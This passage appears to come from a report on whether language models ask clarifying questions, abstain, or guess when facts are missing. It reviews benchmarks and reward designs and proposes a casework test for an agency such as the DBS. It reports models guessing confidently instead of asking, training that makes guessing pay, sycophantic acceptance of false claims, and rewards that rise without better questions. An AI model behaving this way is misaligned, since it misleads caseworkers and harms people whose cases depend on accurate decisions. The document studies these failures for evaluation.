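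*LexPilot* (2026), a test based on consultations about Chinese civil law, also suggests that noticing a gap and asking about it are different skills. A specialised legal model was relatively good at detecting omissions but worse than most general models at writing a useful question about them.

### What newer models do

Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, tested more recent models on real requests to a commercial assistant. They took 250 complete requests and made two vaguer versions of each. For example, "Help me summarize this article into five bullet points focusing on the economic implications" became "Help me work on this article." GPT-5.4 responded with a question to about 11 percent of the vaguest requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 to about 8 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro to about 4 percent.

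Guessing a missing fact instead of asking for it may be reasonable in everyday chat, since the user can see a wrong guess and correct it. But a caseworker who reads a fluent summary may not notice that the model guessed.

Telling a model to ask for missing facts can make it ask more often even when nothing is missing. When Zhang and colleagues gave this instruction to a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, it asked about 47 percent of the vaguest requests, up from 2 percent, but it also asked about 43 percent of the complete ones.

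*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models could often recognise an ambiguous question when asked whether it was ambiguous, but rarely sought clarification when they had to answer it. Adding retrieved documents made them even less likely to ask or to mention that information was missing. This is worrying for tools that summarise a bundle of evidence, although the study did not test casework.

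More reasoning before answering does not seem to help models ask for missing facts either. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) tested models on unclear programming requests and found that nearly all of them asked fewer questions than the task required, even when they could reason first. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more questions than others, but many of them did not address what was unclear.

Some models ask too much. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, showed three models 50 synthetic patients, each with 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of the evidence. The models could make a diagnosis, ask for one more fact or hand the case to a clinician, and they did not know how much evidence was hidden. With all of it on display, Qwen 3.8 27B still asked for more in 50 percent of cases, compared with 6 percent for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 2 percent for GPT 5.6 Terra. (Asking was not always a mistake, because a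 record can be complete and still leave the diagnosis open.)

They also tested whether Qwen asked useful questions by comparing the fact it chose with one picked at random from the same patient's hidden evidence. It reached a correct diagnosis in 44 percent of cases with the chosen fact and 38 percent with the random one, a difference that could be due to chance. The chosen fact seemed mainly to make Qwen more likely to give a diagnosis at all. It gave one in 68 percent of cases, compared with 57 percent with the random fact, but those diagnoses were no more accurate. A model that behaved this way in a benefits office would ask one question and then recommend stopping a payment with more confidence than the answer justified.

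### Why guessing pays

When nobody can supply the missing fact, the model should decline to give a definite answer, which researchers call abstaining. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. In one example, a dog owner asks how much of a drug to give at 5 milligrams per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight.

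Larger models were hardly any better at abstaining than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24 percent less, on average, than versions without it. Their written reasoning sometimes expressed doubt but still ended in a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally recognize, to some extent, that a problem cannot be solved, but fail to act on it. Kirichenko and colleagues increased abstention in their tests with a carefully worded instruction, though they doubt that it fixes the underlying weakness.

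The rewards used in training offer a likely explanation. Kirichenko and colleagues tested one family of models after each stage of its training, and found that the stage which rewards verifiably correct answers made abstention worse. Suppose a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing. A model with a 25 percent chance of being right earns 0.25 points on average by guessing, and nothing by admitting that it can't tell. If a wrong answer instead costs c points, a guess with probability p of being right earns

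p − c(1 − p)

on average, so abstaining is better whenever p is below c/(1 + c). With a penalty of four points, the model should answer only if it is at least 80 percent sure. This is the same trade-off that sets an agency's threshold for acting.

Developers can also train a model directly to abstain. They take problems with known answers, delete a fact that each one needs, and reward the model for saying that the incomplete version has no answer. They must keep the intact versions in the training set and reward correct answers to them, or the model will learn to abstain every time. But if the caseworker knows the missing fact, or can find it out with one phone call, it is more useful for the model to ask for it than only to abstain.

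### Rewarding a good question

Training a model to ask starts in much the same way, with researchers removing something from complete cases. The model then attempts each incomplete case several times, and a simulated user with access to the complete case answers any questions it asks. The software scores the attempts and adjusts the model to make the better ones more likely, so what the model learns depends on the scoring.

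Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, score a question by how much the reply helps to predict the right answer:

reward = log P(right answer, given the reply) − log P(right answer, without the reply)

Suppose the right decision on a report is to investigate. The model asks where the former partner lives, and the screener replies that he moved back on Sunday. If the software gives the right decision a probability of 30 percent without this reply and 60 percent with it, the reward is log 2, or about 0.69. A question about the child's favourite subject would leave the probability at 30 percent, so the reward would be zero.

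A frozen copy of the model calculates these probabilities, so training cannot change how questions are scored. When the researchers let the model in training score its own questions, it more often failed to ask when it should have, and its answers got much worse.

This reward does not measure how useful the information is for the decision. A rise from 10 to 20 percent also earns 0.69, even though the model would still recommend closing the report. The researchers partly make up for this by also rewarding the final answer.

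They also reward the model for asking only when a question is unclear. The model gains 0.3 points if it asks about an unclear question and loses 0.3 if it doesn't. It also loses 0.3 for asking about a clear question, and gets nothing for answering one directly. Without this reward, the model asked about only 17 percent of unclear questions. In a test on financial tables, a fairly small model trained with both rewards asked about 87 percent of the unclear questions and 26 percent of the clear ones. Its answers scored 0.80 for overlap with the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Before training, the same type of model scored 0.31 when it answered directly and 0.18 when it had to ask every time.

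About 16 percent of the questions in that dataset were unclear. Out of 1,000 questions, the trained model would ask for clarification on about 140 of the 160 unclear ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones. Although both percentages look respectable, about three in five of its clarifying questions would be needless.

Zhang and colleagues got a better balance by mapping out, before training, the questions a model might ask at each point in a conversation. They scored each question by the facts it recovered immediately and by how good the final answer was likely to be. After training on these scores, Qwen3.5-27B asked for clarification on about 91 percent of the vaguest requests and only 5 percent of the complete ones. The skill carried over only partly to a different set of ambiguous questions, where the trained model asked for clarification about 16 percent of the time and the original about 1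 percent. An agency should not assume that a model trained on shopping advice and article summaries will ask the right questions about a child.

Rewards can also rise without any improvement in the questions. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026) describes this happening during training on MediQ. If a model ignores the answers it gets, good questions earn barely more reward than bad ones, so training does little to improve its questions. *ALFA* (2025) trains models to ask better clinical questions and tests that skill separately, changing only the component that writes the question and keeping the ones that decide when to ask and which diagnosis to give.

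### Giving way to a mistaken caseworker

The simulated users in these methods answer truthfully from the complete case. A model trained this way never receives a reply it should doubt, so it may learn to treat whatever the user says as true.

Language models already tend to agree too much with the user, which researchers call "sycophancy". A likely cause is that developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often prefer to hear that they are right. AbstentionBench tests a related weakness with questions that rest on a false statement. In casework, an example would be "Why did the court lift the father's restraining order?" when the order is still in force. Models persistently struggled with such questions and often answered them as if the statement were true. The questions test whether a model notices a false claim, but not whether it stands by a correct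 answer when the user insists otherwise.

In casework, it would be wrong to make the model generally more resistant to what caseworkers tell it, because it asks them questions in order to get facts that are not in the file. If a screener says that the former partner is in prison and the file doesn't mention him, the model cannot tell whether she is right. It should use the claim, record that it came from her, and state which part of its conclusion depends on it. If the file contains a visitor log that he signed last Tuesday, the model should point out the conflict and ask her how she knows.

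### A proposed test for casework

No agency appears to have run a test like the one proposed here, which would present every case in several versions. One case could be a referral to the DBS in which a care home resident accuses a care worker of slapping him on 3 March. The complete file would include a staff rota showing that she was abroad on leave all that week.

| Version | What changes | What the model should do |
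|---|---|---|
| Complete | Nothing | Cite the rota and decide without asking |
| Incomplete | The rota and every mention of her leave are missing | Ask whether she was at work that day |
| Irrelevant claim | The caseworker adds that she often hands in paperwork late | Reach the same decision as before |
| False claim | The caseworker says that the rota shows her on duty | Point out that the rota shows her on leave |

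Before any model sees the cases, several experienced caseworkers would agree on the right decision for each complete file. The withheld fact must change the best decision. It should favour taking the referral further in half the cases and closing it in the other half, so that a model can't score well by always favouring the same outcome. A simulated caseworker would hold the missing fact and reveal it only when asked for it.

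Suppose a model asks a question in 70 of 100 incomplete cases and in 20 of the 100 complete versions. It asks 50 percentage points more often when a fact is missing. This difference is a better measure than the score on incomplete cases alone, where a model that always asks would score 100 and one that ignores the file and asks in a random 70 percent of cases would score 70. For both of those models, the difference is zero.

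A model could still do well on both measures by asking "Can you tell me more?" whenever a file looks incomplete. The test should also count how often the model asks for the specific fact that is missing, and how often its final decision is right. In the table, each model decides correctly in 90 percent of the incomplete cases where it obtains the fact, and in 40 percent of those where it doesn't.

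| | Selective model | Model that always asks |
|---|---|---|
| Questions in 100 incomplete cases | 70 | 100 |
| Questions in 100 complete cases | 20 | 100 |
| Questions that target the missing fact | 50 | 30 |
| Right decisions in the incomplete cases | 65 | 55 |

The false claims need a separate comparison. If a model gets 90 of the 100 complete cases right but only 60 after the caseworker adds a false claim, the false claims have made at least 30 right decisions wrong. A model that ignored everything she said would still get all 90 right, but it would do badly on the incomplete cases because it would also ignore her answers to its questions.

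With 100 cases of each kind, the margin of error is about 9 points for the figure of 70 and 8 points for the figure of 20. If a new model asks in 74 incomplete cases instead of 70, the difference is too small to show an improvement.

An agency would also have to adjust the results for its own mix of cases, because real files are not split evenly between complete and incomplete. If one in ten of the 1,200 referrals the DBS receives each month lacked a decisive fact, this model would generate 84 questions about those 120 cases and 216 about the other 1,080. At ten minutes each, the 216 needless questions would take 36 hours of staff time a month. That time could be worth spending if the other 84 questions led to better decisions about who may work with children, but only 60 of them would target the missing fact.

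### What a field trial would add

Test writers know which fact they removed, but nobody knows what is missing from a real referral. The fact that matters most may be one that no file has ever contained. The simulated caseworker also knows the answer and gives it at once, while a real one may have to write to the care home and wait a fortnight. She may also choose whatever reply gets rid of the question, much as Polish counsellors ticked the nearest available answer. A model that asks sensible questions about short test files may still miss the gap in a bundle of several hundred pages.

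A field trial could randomly divide incoming referrals into three groups. In the first, caseworkers would see only the summary. In the second, they would also see any question the model generated. In the third, they would see the summary and a fixed question, such as "What do you know about this case that is not in the file?" The fixed question would take almost no effort to add, so if it worked as well as the model's tailored questions, the agency would not need to train a model to ask.

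To measure success, a second caseworker could decide each case afresh from the original documents and everything learned since, without seeing the summary or the first decision. Later events would be a poor measure, since the DBS may never hear of anything that follows from a closed referral. The second review would take a lot of staff time, because someone would have to read every file again. Suppose 10 percent of decisions are wrong with the summary alone and good questions would reduce this to 7 percent. The trial would need about 1,350 referrals in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement. At 1,200 referrals a month, that would take between three and four months.
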